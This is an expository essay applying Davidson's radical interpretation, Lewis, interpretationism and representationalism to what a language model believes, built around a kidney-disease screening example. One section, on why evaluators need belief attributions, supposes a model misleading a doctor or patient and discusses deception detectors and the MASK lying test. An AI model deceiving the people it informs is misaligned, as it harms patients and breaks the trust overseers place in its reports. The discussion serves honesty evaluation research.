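# Behavioural evidence and the content of a language model's beliefs

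## What is being asked when someone asks what a language model believes?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Researchers who test them often describe their results in terms of belief, saying that a model believes a claim, doubts it, or knows that the answer it just gave is false. Philosophers have long argued over how to work out people's beliefs from what they say and do, and their theories bear directly on what these tests can establish.

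Suppose a model receives the profile of a seventy-year-old male non-smoker with no diabetes, high blood pressure or history of heart disease. It outputs a 30% probability that he has chronic kidney disease and recommends a screening test. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave nine models cases like this one, using patient data from a United States health survey. The 30% figure is illustrative and does not come from their paper. What does the model believe about this man?

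Someone who asks what a language model believes may be asking whether it has any beliefs at all. Many philosophers think it doesn't. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, which language models cannot plausibly have. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe other sceptics who regard talk of a model's beliefs as a category error, or at best a useful pretence.

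The question may also assume that the model has some beliefs and ask which ones. The model might believe that this man has a 30% chance of kidney disease, that 30% of people with records like his get the diagnosis, or that a doctor reading the record would write down 30%. Someone can be fairly sure that a model has beliefs and still be quite unsure what they are. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) finds the evidence quite strong that models represent the world, but leaves open exactly what in the world they represent. This report is about which beliefs a model has. A sceptic can read it as asking what would settle what a model's beliefs were if it had any.

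The *content* of a belief is the claim about the world that someone who holds it accepts, such as that a patient has kidney disease. Content determines what would make the belief true, which here is the patient having the disease. It is separate from confidence, since one doctor can be 30% sure of a claim and another 90% sure of the same claim. It is also separate from the words a speaker produces. Goldstein and Levinstein imagine a person who knows no French and pronounces French sentences by sound alone. Whether the sentences mean anything when that person says them is a separate question from what the person believes.

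Behaviour might bear on the content of a model's beliefs in two ways. The *evidential question* is whether an observer can find out what a model believes from its behaviour. The *constitutive question* is whether facts about behaviour make it the case that the model believes one thing and not another. A high temperature, for example, is evidence of an infection, but it is not the infection itself, and some infections occur without one. A fever, however, consists in a high temperature, so there is no further fact about whether someone has a fever once their temperature is known.

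The difference matters most when two accounts of a model's beliefs fit everything it does equally well. If behaviour is only evidence of belief, one account may still be right, but an observer can't tell which from behaviour alone. If believing consists in behaving a certain way, neither account is more right than the other.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of numerical weights arranged in layers. Software splits the patient's profile into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer revises these lists using the surrounding tokens, so the list for the "No" after "diabetes" comes to differ from the list for the "No" after "hypertension". After the last layer, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and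 runs the network again, producing the recommendation to screen the patient token by token. The choice of token usually involves chance, so the same prompt can yield 30% on one run and 20% on the next.

The weights come from training. In *pretraining*, an algorithm runs the network over websites, books, articles and code, often trillions of words, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the network's predictions of the next token. In *posttraining*, developers adjust the weights further, using sample conversations and then responses that people or other AI systems have rated. Pretraining rewards plausible continuations of text, and Goldstein and Levinstein concede that it puts no direct pressure on a network to represent the world. But they argue that representing the world may help a network continue text plausibly, since some grasp of physics will help it predict the next word of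 a physics textbook.

### What counts as behavioural evidence

Behavioural evidence consists of a system's statements, choices and actions across prompts and situations. It includes the probabilities the network assigns to possible next tokens, but not its *activations*, the temporary numbers inside the network while it processes text.

The simplest kind is assertion. When asked how likely the man is to have kidney disease, the model picks "Somewhat unlikely" from five options. A stated probability is more exact. Smolin and Wilder asked for one between 0 and 1.

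A model's choices are also evidence of what it believes, because decision theory links belief to action. Smolin and Wilder described a bet that gains *r* points if the patient has the disease, loses one point if he doesn't, and leaves the score unchanged if declined. For someone with confidence *p* that the patient has the disease, the expected gain from accepting is *pr* − (1 − *p*), which is positive whenever *p* is above 1/(*r* + 1). A model that is 30% confident should therefore recommend accepting at four to one, where the threshold is 20%, and declining at two to one, where it is 33.3%.

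They also posed the same decision in other words. In one version, they told the model to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 20%. In another, missing a sick patient was four times as bad as screening a healthy one. The arithmetic is the same in all three, so an observer can check whether a model answers consistently. If the model recommends screening at the 20% threshold but turns down the bet at four to one, it seems to contradict itself, though Smolin and Wilder allow that a dislike of risk might explain the difference.

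A model connected to other software can also make tool calls, which are instructions that the software carries out. In a hospital, it might look up the man's earlier blood results or book the test itself. Smolin and Wilder's experiments include no tool calls. Goldstein and Levinstein use the example of programming, where models now split a large task into parts, write the code, test it and revise the plan when the tests fail. An interpreter would naturally say that the model has beliefs about the state of the code. Goldstein and Levinstein have reservations, however, because the goals come from a user's prompt and the model starts each session with no memory of the last.

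Degrees of belief are especially hard to measure. Millière and Buckner report an argument by Keeling and Street (2025) that none of the usual methods is reliable. The confidence a model states depends partly on chance, because the software samples tokens at random. Counting how often an answer recurs over many runs doesn't help much, because the count depends on settings that the user controls. And the probability of the token "Yes" is the probability of a piece of text, which is different from confidence that a patient is ill. These are good reasons not to identify a belief with any single output, but they are weaker objections to comparing many different outputs for the same patient, as Smolin and Wilder do.

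### Two views of what a belief is

*Interpretationism* is the view that a system has the beliefs and desires that best explain its behaviour as that of a rational agent. Smolin and Wilder quote a formulation by Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman (2025): a system has certain beliefs and desires "if and only if its actions are predicted sufficiently well" by supposing that it is rational and has them. Beliefs are attributed together with desires because actions depend on both. Someone who is thirty per cent confident that a patient has a disease will order a screening test only if they mind a missed disease more than an unnecessary test. The phrase "if and only if" means that successful prediction is what having a belief amounts to, not just a sign of it.

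The view comes from Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett. Davidson described how an interpreter could work out what a stranger believes and what the stranger's words mean at the same time. Dennett held that a system is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer" if people can predict it well by treating it as a rational agent (*AI Wellbeing*, 2025).

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) consider what interpretationism would imply about language models. They start from the rival idea that models are cultural technologies like printing presses, which pass on what people have written and believe nothing. This idea has difficulty explaining cases where a model invents a name for something it has just made, such as part of a picture composed of typed characters (Millière and Buckner's example), because no earlier human text can have given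 that name its reference. Beliefs and intentions would explain the case more simply, so anyone with some confidence in interpretationism has some evidence that models have them.

According to Millière and Buckner, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2025) make a bolder argument on similar grounds. They argue that people reliably recognise when a model has answered a question, and that answering a question presupposes beliefs. Smolin and Wilder don't take sides on the nature of belief, and test only whether attributing beliefs to a model helps an observer predict what it will do.

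*Representationalism* is the view that a belief is an internal state that has content and plays a certain role in the system. Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske are among its best-known defenders. On this view, if the model believes that the man may have kidney disease, something inside the network must stand for that possibility and help cause the recommendation.

According to Millière and Buckner, theorists have largely agreed that an internal state stands for something only if it reliably carries information about that thing and the system uses this information. The state must also be capable of error, and this condition is harder to meet than it sounds. Flies trigger a certain state in a frog's brain, and occasionally bees do too. If the state stood for whatever caused it, it would stand for flies-or-bees, and the frog would never be mistaken. Theorists usually answer that the state stands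 for what evolution (or, in a model's case, training) selected it to detect.

Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein (2024) defend a representationalist account of belief for language models and find the evidence so far inconclusive. Goldstein and Levinstein consider both views and don't choose between them. They think the representationalist has the easier job, because researchers can inspect everything inside a network, whereas behavioural evidence about a model is much more limited than behavioural evidence about a person.

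An interpretationist will naturally answer yes to the constitutive question, because on this view a system's beliefs depend only on its behaviour and the circumstances in which it occurs. A representationalist will naturally answer no, and a thought experiment that Ned Block published in 1981 shows why. Block imagined a machine that holds intelligent conversations by looking up each remark in a table of all possible exchanges. Suppose its replies about the patient match the language model's word for word. A representationalist can still deny that the machine believes what the model believes, since the table may contain nothing that functions as a belief about kidneys. An interpretationist must either attribute the same beliefs to the machine or accept that beliefs depend on something besides behaviour.

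Millière and Buckner point out that real models are not like Block's machine, because they produce text that appears nowhere in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. Block's case therefore shows that the two views differ, but not that models lack beliefs. A representationalist can still use behaviour as evidence of belief, as a doctor uses temperature as evidence of illness.

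Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, urged caution about saying that a language model believes something. He argued that someone who gives a model the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is really asking which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of human writing. By the same reasoning, someone who asks a model for the chance of kidney disease is really asking what text tends to follow a record like this one. Shanahan accepted talk of belief as shorthand, as when people say a phone "thinks" it is in the car park. But he thought that belief in the full sense requires the ability to revise one's view in the light of evidence from the world, and that only the whole system around a model could have this ability. He did not rule out that such a system might someday have it.

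Shanahan's examples were mostly simple question-answering programs, and part of his argument is now dated. A system that runs tests and changes its plan when they fail does at least some of what he required. Training rewards next-token prediction, but Millière and Buckner call it a fallacy to infer that prediction is all a model does. Shanahan had considered posttraining and thought it changed little. He still seems right to insist on separating the network from the system built around it. The believer, if there is one, might be the network, a single conversation or a persona that the network produces, and these need not believe the same things.

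### Why evaluators need an answer

Deceiving someone means misleading them knowingly, so we have to know what a model believed to decide whether it deceived a user. Suppose a model tells a doctor that a patient has a 30% chance of kidney problems, and later writes to the patient that his kidneys are almost certainly fine. If it believed the 30% figure throughout, it misled the patient. If it believed throughout what it wrote to the patient, it misled the doctor. If its belief changed between the two conversations, it may not have misled either of them.

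According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), whether deception is strategic or merely reflexive depends on the deceiver's beliefs, and language models' beliefs shift with context far more than those of people or animals. Tests of honesty also depend on identifying beliefs. Smolin and Wilder observe that MASK, a test of lying that Richard Ren and colleagues introduced in 2025, depends on the assumption that a tester can elicit a model's beliefs and judge its lies against them.

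Goldstein and Levinstein find the same difficulty in inconsistent answers. Models often respond quite differently when a question changes only slightly. The model may have no settled belief on the matter, or it may have one and sometimes state something else, in which case the inconsistency is evidence of lying.

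## How does radical interpretation work out beliefs from behaviour?

A German speaker looks out of a window and says "Es schneit". An interpreter who knew that these words mean that it is snowing could infer what she believes about the weather. An interpreter who knew what she believed could guess fairly well what the words mean. Someone who knows no German and nothing about the speaker has neither fact to work from, and can observe only that she accepts the sentence. Her acceptance depends on both her beliefs and the meanings of her words, and Davidson called it a "vector of two forces", according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*.

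*Radical interpretation* is the attempt to work out a speaker's beliefs and meanings together, using only their observable behaviour and its circumstances. Davidson started by assuming that the speaker is mostly right. Neil Wilson had named a version of this assumption the *principle of charity* in 1959.

In Wilson's example, a man called Charles says that someone he calls "Caesar" conquered Gaul, crossed the Rubicon, was murdered on the Ides of March, overused a Latin construction called the ablative absolute, and married Boadicea. Wilson's rule was to interpret the name as referring to whoever makes the largest number of these statements true. Julius Caesar makes all of them true except the one about the marriage. Boadicea's actual husband, a British king called Prasutagus, makes that one true and little or nothing else. So "Caesar" means Julius Caesar, and Charles falsely believes that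 Julius Caesar married Boadicea.

An interpreter who applies charity can still find mistakes. Wilson's interpreter can attribute a mistake about Julius Caesar to Charles, but only because Charles's other statements show whom he is talking about. The result depends on what the interpreter knows, since someone with a poor grasp of Roman history would count different statements as true. Wilson also made the problem easy, because his interpreter already understands "conquered", "Gaul" and every other word that Charles uses, and has just one name to work out.

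### From translation to interpretation

In *Word and Object* (1960), Davidson's mentor W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language nobody has ever translated. She starts with remarks that seem to be about something conspicuous, such as a rabbit running past, and translates each as the sentence she would say in the speaker's place. Then she divides the remarks into words, guesses an equivalent for each word, and uses her guesses to translate sentences about things nobody present can see. Quine called this *radical translation*. He warned that if people seem to be saying something "startlingly false", the linguist has probably misunderstood their language.

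In *Radical Interpretation* (1973), Davidson kept Quine's scenario but replaced the translation manual with a theory in which the interpreter uses her own sentences to state the conditions under which the speaker's sentences are true. This theory connects the speaker's words with the world, whereas a manual that pairs Urdu sentences with Finnish ones doesn't help a reader who knows neither language. Davidson also allowed the interpreter more kinds of evidence. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains, he let the interpreter identify when a speaker holds a sentence true, whereas Quine gave a special role to simple perceptual stimulation.

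### Davidson's procedure

The interpreter begins by recording which sentences the speaker holds true, and when. She can do this before she understands any of them, because holding true is the same attitude whatever the sentence means. Suppose the speaker volunteers "Es schneit" on some winter days, nods when other people say it on those days, and shakes her head at it in July. With enough observations, the interpreter can generalise:

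*The speaker holds "Es schneit" true at a time if and only if it is snowing near her at that time.*

Some sentences give no clue of this kind. She will accept the German for "two plus two is four" in any weather.

The generalisation is about what the speaker accepts. To get from there to what the sentence means, the interpreter assumes that the speaker is mostly right about her surroundings. If she accepts the sentence only when it is snowing, and she is usually right about such things, then the following is probably correct too:

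*"Es schneit", spoken by her at a time, is true if and only if it is snowing near her at that time.*

Davidson breaks the circle by having the interpreter assume what the speaker believes, at least for simple remarks about things in view, so that only the meanings are left to work out.

She can't continue one sentence at a time, because a language has no longest sentence. Davidson therefore asked for a *theory of truth*, a type of theory that the logician Alfred Tarski had developed for formal languages. It consists of a finite set of rules from which the truth conditions of every sentence follow. For a scrap of German, the rules might be these:

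- "Schnee" refers to snow.
- "Ist weiss" is true of a thing if and only if the thing is white.
- A name followed by a predicate makes a sentence that is true if and only if the predicate is true of what the name refers to.
- Two sentences joined by "und" make a sentence that is true if and only if both of them are true.

It follows that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white, and the rule for "und" extends the theory to sentences of any length. Williams makes the same point in *Davidson on reference* with an even smaller language, which contains infinitely many sentences even though they are all built from "Asa runs" and words for "not" and "and".

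Snow is white and grass is green, so it is correct, as a matter of logic, that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if grass is green. This raises the objection that an interpreter could end up with that statement in her theory. Davidson answered that she has to derive it from rules for the words, and those rules will give wrong results for other sentences. If "Schnee" refers to grass, then a speaker who points at a snowdrift and says "Das ist Schnee" is wrong, and so is everyone else who talks about snow. The theory also has to hold in situations that haven't arisen, and if grass turned brown, German speakers would still accept "Schnee ist weiss".

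The interpreter's first attempt will attribute some odd beliefs to the speaker, so the next step is to adjust for error. Suppose the speaker says "Es schneit" when ash from a bonfire drifts past the window. The sentence may mean only that something pale is falling. But if she goes outside, touches the ash and takes the remark back, the better explanation is that she mistook the ash for snow. The interpreter revises the attributed beliefs, uses them to correct the meanings, then uses the corrected meanings to check the beliefs again, repeating this until neither needs much further change.

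The account so far treats acceptance as yes or no, but belief comes in degrees. Davidson used preferences and choices to measure those degrees, which creates another circularity, because choices depend on desires as well as beliefs. A speaker who turns down a bet on snow may doubt that it will snow, or she may not want the prize.

Davidson drew on a solution by the philosopher Frank Ramsey. Suppose the speaker values one prize at *a* and another at *b*, where *a* is greater than *b*, and doesn't care about snow for its own sake. The interpreter offers her a choice between two gambles. One pays the better prize if it snows tomorrow and the worse prize if it doesn't, and the other does the reverse. If her confidence in snow is *p*, the gambles are worth *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* and *pb* + (1 − *p*)*a* to her. The difference is (2*p* − 1)(*a* − *b*). If she is indifferent between the gambles, this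 difference is zero, so *p* must be one half, however much she values the prizes.

The interpreter can then use an event that the speaker considers as likely as not to measure how much she values different prizes. If she is indifferent between a third prize for certain and a gamble on that event for one of the other two, the third prize's value is halfway between theirs. Repeating this gives the interpreter a scale of value, which can be used to measure any of her other degrees of belief. If she is indifferent between a prize worth *c* for certain and a gamble that pays *a* if a patient is ill and *b* if he isn't, her confidence that he is ill is (*c* − *b*)/(*a* − *b*).

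Davidson's interpreter doesn't yet know the speaker's language, so she can't use it to describe gambles to the speaker. The evidence therefore now includes which sentences the speaker would prefer to be true, in addition to those the speaker holds true, as Gross notes in *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics*. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* quotes Davidson as saying that beliefs are "best understood in their role of rationalizing choices or preferences".

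### The two parts of charity

Davidson later separated two assumptions he had been calling charity. *Coherence* is the assumption that the speaker is largely consistent and reasons more or less logically. *Correspondence* is the assumption that she is largely right about the facts as the interpreter sees them, especially about her surroundings.

An interpreter identifies a speaker's logical words by assuming that she is coherent. If adding a word to sentences that she accepts reliably produces sentences that she rejects, the word probably means "not", but only if she avoids contradicting herself. Davidson didn't regard this assumption as a kindness to the speaker. Ludwig's *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity* explains why with the example of a woman who believes that there is a gun in the desk drawer. To believe this, she must also believe that guns fire bullets, that drawers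 open and have space inside them, and much else. If her other beliefs were incoherent, there would be no reason to say that she believed there was a gun in the drawer.

Psychologists have found that people often reason badly, but Ludwig argues that such findings depend on assuming some coherence in the subjects. In one experiment, subjects see four cards marked E, C, 5 and 4, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They have to turn over the fewest cards that will show whether every card with a vowel has an odd number on its other side. The answer is E and 4, but many people choose E and 5. To count this as a mistake, Ludwig says, an experimenter has to assume that the subjects understood the instructions, wanted to follow them and acted sensibly on what they believed. I think he is right about this, and the same goes for any test that reveals an inconsistency in a language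 model.

Ludwig finds three versions of correspondence in Davidson's work: that speakers mostly agree with the interpreter, that the sentences they hold true are mostly true, and that their beliefs are mostly true, especially those about their surroundings. He argues that only the version about beliefs helps the interpreter get started. If someone's beliefs about her surroundings are mostly true, then a belief that comes and goes with the snow is probably about snow. Whether most of anyone's beliefs must be true is a separate and much more contentious question.

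Someone could apparently satisfy coherence without correspondence. Ludwig mentions the old example of a flawless reasoner whom a demon deceives about everything around him. An interpreter who knew only that the reasoner's beliefs fitted together would not know what they were about.

### What should an interpreter say about someone who has been misinformed?

Suppose Charles learned his history from a single book that mistakenly credited Caesar with Hannibal's career. Charles now says that Caesar came from Carthage, took elephants across the Alps, won the battle of Cannae and conquered Gaul. If the interpreter picks whichever meaning makes the most of these statements true, "Caesar" will mean Hannibal, since three of the four are true of Hannibal. This seems wrong, because Charles has false beliefs about Caesar that he picked up from a bad book.

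Richard Grandy proposed a different rule in 1973, the *principle of humanity*. An interpreter should assume that a speaker's beliefs and desires relate to each other and to the world in an intelligible way. In Daniel Dennett's wording, she should attribute the propositional attitudes (states with content, such as beliefs and desires) that "one supposes one would have oneself in those circumstances". Anyone who had read only that book would have believed that Caesar won at Cannae, so by this rule Charles believes it too.

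Lewis (1974), in an essay also titled *Radical Interpretation*, reaches the same conclusion as Davidson with a more exact argument. He suggests that there must be some common method of learning from evidence that would lead approximately to the interpreter's beliefs from her evidence and approximately to the speaker's beliefs from his. The interpreter should therefore attribute to the speaker the errors she would have made with his evidence and training. Lewis also allows that training can change the method itself. If Charles's teachers had taught him to believe anything in print, Lewis could attribute mistakes to him that a more careful reader of the same book would have avoided.

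Davidson's position is closer to theirs than the usual slogan about maximising agreement suggests. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls that slogan misleading, because his interpreter also uses what she knows about the speaker's history and psychology, and attributes false beliefs when that background makes them reasonable. So he would presumably also avoid interpreting talk of Caesar as talk of Hannibal.

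The larger disagreement is over where to start. Lewis imagines someone who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his past and the workings of all his parts, and has to derive Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings from them. Lewis is asking the constitutive question of how the physical facts determine the others, not offering a practical method. His physical facts include everything inside Karl's head, so they go well beyond behavioural evidence.

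Besides charity, Lewis lists five constraints on the solution. Karl's beliefs and desires must give him good reasons for what he does. What he says must fit a convention of truthfulness, under which speakers try to say only what is true and expect the same of each other. His sentences must normally express things he believes, unless he has a reason to deceive. The rules for his language must be finite and preferably simple. The solution must assign him the same beliefs whether he states them in his language or the interpreter states them in hers.

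Lewis thinks that Davidson's procedure gives speech too much weight relative to other behaviour. He would rather start by working out Karl's beliefs and desires from all of Karl's behaviour and the evidence Karl has had over his life, treating speech as one more movement to explain. He would ask what Karl's words mean only after that.

### Interpreting a text-only model from scratch

Suppose a language model wrote only in a language that nobody else knew, and an interpreter had to find out what it believed about a patient's kidneys. In some ways she would be better off than any field linguist, because she could run the model as often as she liked, rerun it with one symbol of the prompt changed, and see the probability of every possible next symbol.

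The interpreter would first need to know which sentences the model holds true. The probability the model assigns to a piece of text is not its confidence that the text is true, so she would have to find the symbols that work like "yes" and "no". Posttraining might help here, because it gives questions and answers a regular form. She could then use coherence to look for "not" and "and", and perhaps for numerals, since arithmetic has a distinctive pattern. I expect she would learn a lot about how the model's sentences relate to one another.

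The interpreter would get stuck on correspondence, because she and the model have no shared scene. When a German speaker says "Es schneit", both the speaker and the interpreter can see the snow. The model has only the prompt. If the interpreter looks for whatever varies with the model's answers, she will find patterns of symbols in the patient's record. If she can examine the patients herself, she might also discover that the answers vary with kidney disease. But if she gives the model identical records for a sick man and a healthy man, nothing in its answers will tell her which is which. The answers always correlate at least as closely with the record as with the disease.

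A doctor who saw only the records couldn't tell the two men apart either, and nobody would conclude that her beliefs were about paperwork. But an interpreter could have learned the doctor's word for kidneys elsewhere, by watching her point at a scan or examine a patient. A text-only model offers no such occasions. (Models that take images offer some, and a model that writes and runs code shares files and error messages with anyone watching it.)

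The interpreter would also lack independent signs of what the model wants. She can see a person reach for food or pull a hand away from a fire without knowing a word of that person's language, but everything a text-only model chooses is a string of symbols. Ramsey's method would require her to offer the model prizes, which she could describe only in the language she was trying to learn. Smolin and Wilder's bets, which offer points for a correct diagnosis, would be more text that she couldn't yet interpret.

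Lewis's approach gets her little further if she has only behavioural evidence. It starts from behaviour of every kind, but almost all of this model's behaviour is linguistic. Lewis would also let her examine the network and its training, but then she would no longer be relying on behavioural evidence alone. He later changed his mind, arguing in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (Lewis 1983) that the right interpretation of Karl is the one that works best for Karl's kind in general. A faulty pocket calculator, for example, can count as storing a number because it is in the state that stores that number in other calculators of the same model. This doesn't help much either, because a language model's kind is presumably other networks like it, and interpreting those presents the same difficulty.

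Under the principle of humanity, interpreters attribute to the model the beliefs they would have in its circumstances. It's hard to know how they could work these out, because nobody has read trillions of words without ever having seen, touched or wanted anything.

In practice, evaluators read a model's English as English. When it writes "chronic kidney disease", they take it to mean chronic kidney disease. They avoid the circle because they have assumed half of the answer, namely what every word means and which outputs count as assertions. The same assumption lets them work out what is at stake in a bet, though they still have to assume that the model cares about winning.

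Evaluators have some grounds for giving a language model's words their ordinary meanings. The model learned from text by people who used the words that way, and it combines them much as those people did. People interpret their neighbours similarly. Davidson said that "interpretation is domestic as well as foreign", and Bennett, in *Davidson Review*, discusses an everyday case in which someone says "connive" and a listener realises that he probably means "conspire". The listener corrects the meaning of one word and relies on ordinary English for the rest. But as Ludwig points out, people interpreting each other also know that they have similar bodies and live in similar environments. An evaluator can't say this of a language model, so the evaluator has to rely more on the model's familiar English.

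Assuming that a model's words have their usual English meanings also affects what counts as a mistake. Suppose a model says that a patient has a 30% chance of kidney disease, but declines a bet on the disease at four to one and accepts one at six to one. If it is maximising its expected points, it is betting as though the chance were between about 14% and 20%. An evaluator who assumes "30%" has its usual meaning will conclude that the model's statement and choices conflict. A radical interpreter would also consider whether the model uses "30%" to express a lower degree of confidence, and could check this against other patients. If the model bets this way whenever it says "30%", and its other percentages differ from its bets just as regularly, reinterpreting the numbers would make its statements and bets consistent. If the gap changes from one patient to the next, reinterpreting the numbers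 alone won't make them consistent.

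## Does charity show that most of a model's beliefs are true?

An interpreter who follows the principle of charity assumes that a speaker, such as a German talking about the weather, is mostly right. Davidson argued that this assumption is bound to be correct, because anyone who has beliefs at all must have mostly true ones. On his view, the interpreter can't end up with a tidy but false account of a speaker who is wrong about nearly everything, because there could be no such speaker. If he was right, and if language models have beliefs, then most of a model's beliefs are true as well.

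In *The Method of Truth in Metaphysics* (1977, reprinted 2001), Davidson argued that error can be local but never massive. He went further in "A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge" (1983), claiming a "legitimate presumption" that any belief is true if it coheres with most of the believer's other beliefs (quoted in *Davidson and coherence*, 2012). In *Davidson's Epistemology*, Sosa (2003) finds two separable arguments behind these claims, one about what interpreters need and one about what causes beliefs.

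The argument from agreement runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone has beliefs only if an interpreter could, in principle, find out what they are.
2. An interpreter can find out what someone believes only by attributing beliefs that mostly agree with her own.
3. There could be an omniscient interpreter, whose own beliefs are all true.
4. If she interpreted someone, she would find that he mostly agreed with her, and whatever they agreed on would be true.
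5. So nobody's beliefs are mostly false.

The argument from causes doesn't mention agreement:

1. In the simplest cases, a belief is about whatever regularly causes the believer to hold it.
2. A belief about its own regular cause is usually true, because the cause is usually present when the belief occurs.
3. Other beliefs get their content partly from their connections with these simple ones.
4. So a believer's general picture of the world is mostly true.

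### Does an interpreter have to find agreement?

Davidson's example is the belief that a cloud is passing in front of the sun. To attribute this belief to someone, an interpreter has to suppose that the person has other beliefs about clouds and the sun, and that these are similar enough to the interpreter's own for "cloud" to be the right word. Stoutland, in *Realism and Anti-Realism in Davidson's Philosophy of Language, II*, quotes Davidson as requiring "endless true beliefs" about a thing before anyone can have even a false belief about it.

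Reynolds (1993), in *Skeptical hypotheses and ‘omniscient’ interpreters*, defends this with the case of someone who has no idea what clouds or the sun are made of. That person still knows that clouds bring rain and shade, that the sun gives light and heat, and that both are too far away to hit with a stone. To be massively wrong about clouds, he would have to deny that they have irregular shapes or appear in the sky, and it would then be hard to say that he was thinking about clouds.

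The premise that an interpreter could understand any believer has less support. Interpreters need agreement to understand a believer, but this shows that believers agree with them only if every believer can be understood. Similarly, a detective needs evidence to solve a crime, but it doesn't follow that every crime leaves evidence. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* argues that Davidson starts from the view that any believer could be understood and never properly defends it. Interpretationists will readily accept this view, but representationalists needn't, since a belief might exist even if nobody could ever work out its content.

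Colin McGinn objected in 1977 that even if each belief gets its content from its relations to many others, those others don't have to be true. Suppose a seventeenth-century villager believes that witches fly at night, sour the milk and meet the devil in the woods. These beliefs are all false, but they are clearly about witches. Davidson could reply that the villager is right about plenty of other things, including milk, woods and the night, and that an interpreter relies on these to understand what he says about witches. So the example shows that someone can be wrong about a whole subject, but not that he can be wrong about everything. Ward (1989), in *Skepticism and Davidson's Omniscient Interpreter Argument*, takes Davidson's side overall but grants McGinn's point that even if a belief's place in a pattern of beliefs settles what it is about, this doesn't show whether the pattern is true.

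McGinn (1986), in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, proposed that an interpreter could instead begin by working out what perceptual experiences a speaker has, and only then attribute beliefs and meanings. If a man seems to see an elephant where there isn't one, the interpreter can attribute a false belief about an elephant to him without assuming that he is mostly right. This is a serious alternative to charity when the speaker is a person, but it is much less useful for a text-only model, which may have no perceptual experiences to start from.

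### The omniscient interpreter

Even if interpreters must find agreement, two people can agree and both be wrong. Jonathan Bennett pointed out that an interpreter whose own beliefs were mostly false might still understand a speaker who shared them. According to Sosa, Barry Stroud distinguished the claim that no interpreter could correctly interpret a speaker while thinking him mostly wrong from the stronger claim that no speaker could *be* mostly wrong. Davidson wanted the stronger claim, but considerations about interpretation support the weaker one.

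Davidson imagined an omniscient interpreter to try to show that beliefs an interpreter would mostly agree with must also be mostly true. She interprets people as anyone else does, by finding agreement, but she makes no mistakes. Davidson argued that she couldn't correctly interpret someone as massively mistaken, and concluded that massive error is "simply unintelligible".

In 1985, Richard Foley and Richard Fumerton questioned Davidson's appeal to a merely possible interpreter. Davidson seemed to rely on the claim that *if* there were an omniscient interpreter, she would find that most of Jones's beliefs were true. But the nearest possible situation with such an interpreter might be very different from the actual one, and Jones might be right there and wrong here. Similarly, if a firm's books would balance if it had an honest accountant, it doesn't follow that they do balance.

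There are at least two ways to repair the argument. Edward (2026), in *Summary of some responses to Donald Davidson’s omniscient interpreter argument against skepticism*, describes one by Anthony Brueckner, who places the interpreter in another possible world and gives her perfect knowledge of this one. Reynolds instead imagines a second world that matches Jones's in every physical and other non-mental respect, except for whatever the interpreter needs to exist. The interpreter finds that Jones is mostly right in that second world. Reynolds argues that Jones must also be mostly right in his own world, since the two are so similar. This assumes that the non-mental facts determine what Jones believes, as Lewis assumed about Karl, and that adding the interpreter changes nothing important.

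Reynolds's version seems to answer Foley and Fumerton, but it still needs an omniscient interpreter to be possible. According to Edward, Kirk Ludwig argued that a sceptic who suspects that most of our beliefs are false has no reason to grant this. If we were mostly wrong, then by Davidson's own rules we couldn't interpret someone who was always right, and so would have no grounds for counting her as a speaker. Tim Crane and Vladimír Svoboda raised a different puzzle, which is that an interpreter who has to learn what others believe isn't omniscient when she starts. They suggested taking her to know only the physical facts, but then found it hard to say what sort of facts her own beliefs would be.

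Davidson eventually gave up the omniscient interpreter. Replying to a critic in 1999, he wrote that any argument she could support "can be made without, and better". This seems right, because an ordinary interpreter matches a speaker's remarks with what she *thinks* is causing them, whereas an omniscient one matches them with what is actually causing them. So the omniscient interpreter helps only if a belief's actual causes determine what it is about, which is the first premise of the argument from causes.

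### Are beliefs about what causes them?

Davidson thought that people learn their first words by associating them with things that both teacher and learner can see. If someone has learned to accept a sentence when there are fires around, she will usually be right when she accepts it, because the fires that prompted her to accept it also gave it its meaning. Stage smoke, for instance, can still fool her on a particular occasion, but on this view she couldn't have been wrong about fire all along.

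Sosa objects that having a concept is different from acquiring it. Having the concept of fire may require only a disposition to respond one way when there is a fire and another way when there isn't. Most people get this disposition from encountering fires, but someone could in principle be born with it. She would understand "fire" without any fire having caused her to, so her having the concept wouldn't prove that there had ever been a fire. Sosa claims only to show that Davidson's argument needs another premise, not to refute it. The needed premise is that nobody could acquire such concepts except through contact with the things they apply to.

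Davidson came to think that his argument rested partly on "a view of the way people are", and not only on reflection about what any believer must be like. If the conclusion depends on facts about how people learn, it doesn't automatically apply to a language model, which learned in a very different way.

The argument can also deliver true beliefs with surprising contents. Reynolds imagines aliens who raise exact replicas of human beings in empty space, thousands of miles from any ordinary object, and stimulate their senses exactly as if they were on Earth. A replica seems to eat breakfast, put on make-up and drive to work, with no food, brushes or car. At first sight she is wrong about everything. Reynolds thinks she isn't, because she acquired her abilities by a long adjustment to the surroundings she actually has. If she doesn't "step out of the path" of a car she seems to see, she really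 will get hurt. (McDowell later used the similar case of a brain in a vat against Davidson.)

If Reynolds is right, an interpreter can't simply give the subject's words the contents they would have on Earth. The subject's beliefs come out mostly true only if they are about something other than breakfast and traffic. Similarly, if a language model's beliefs were about their regular causes, and those causes were patterns in text, most of its beliefs might be true without being about patients.

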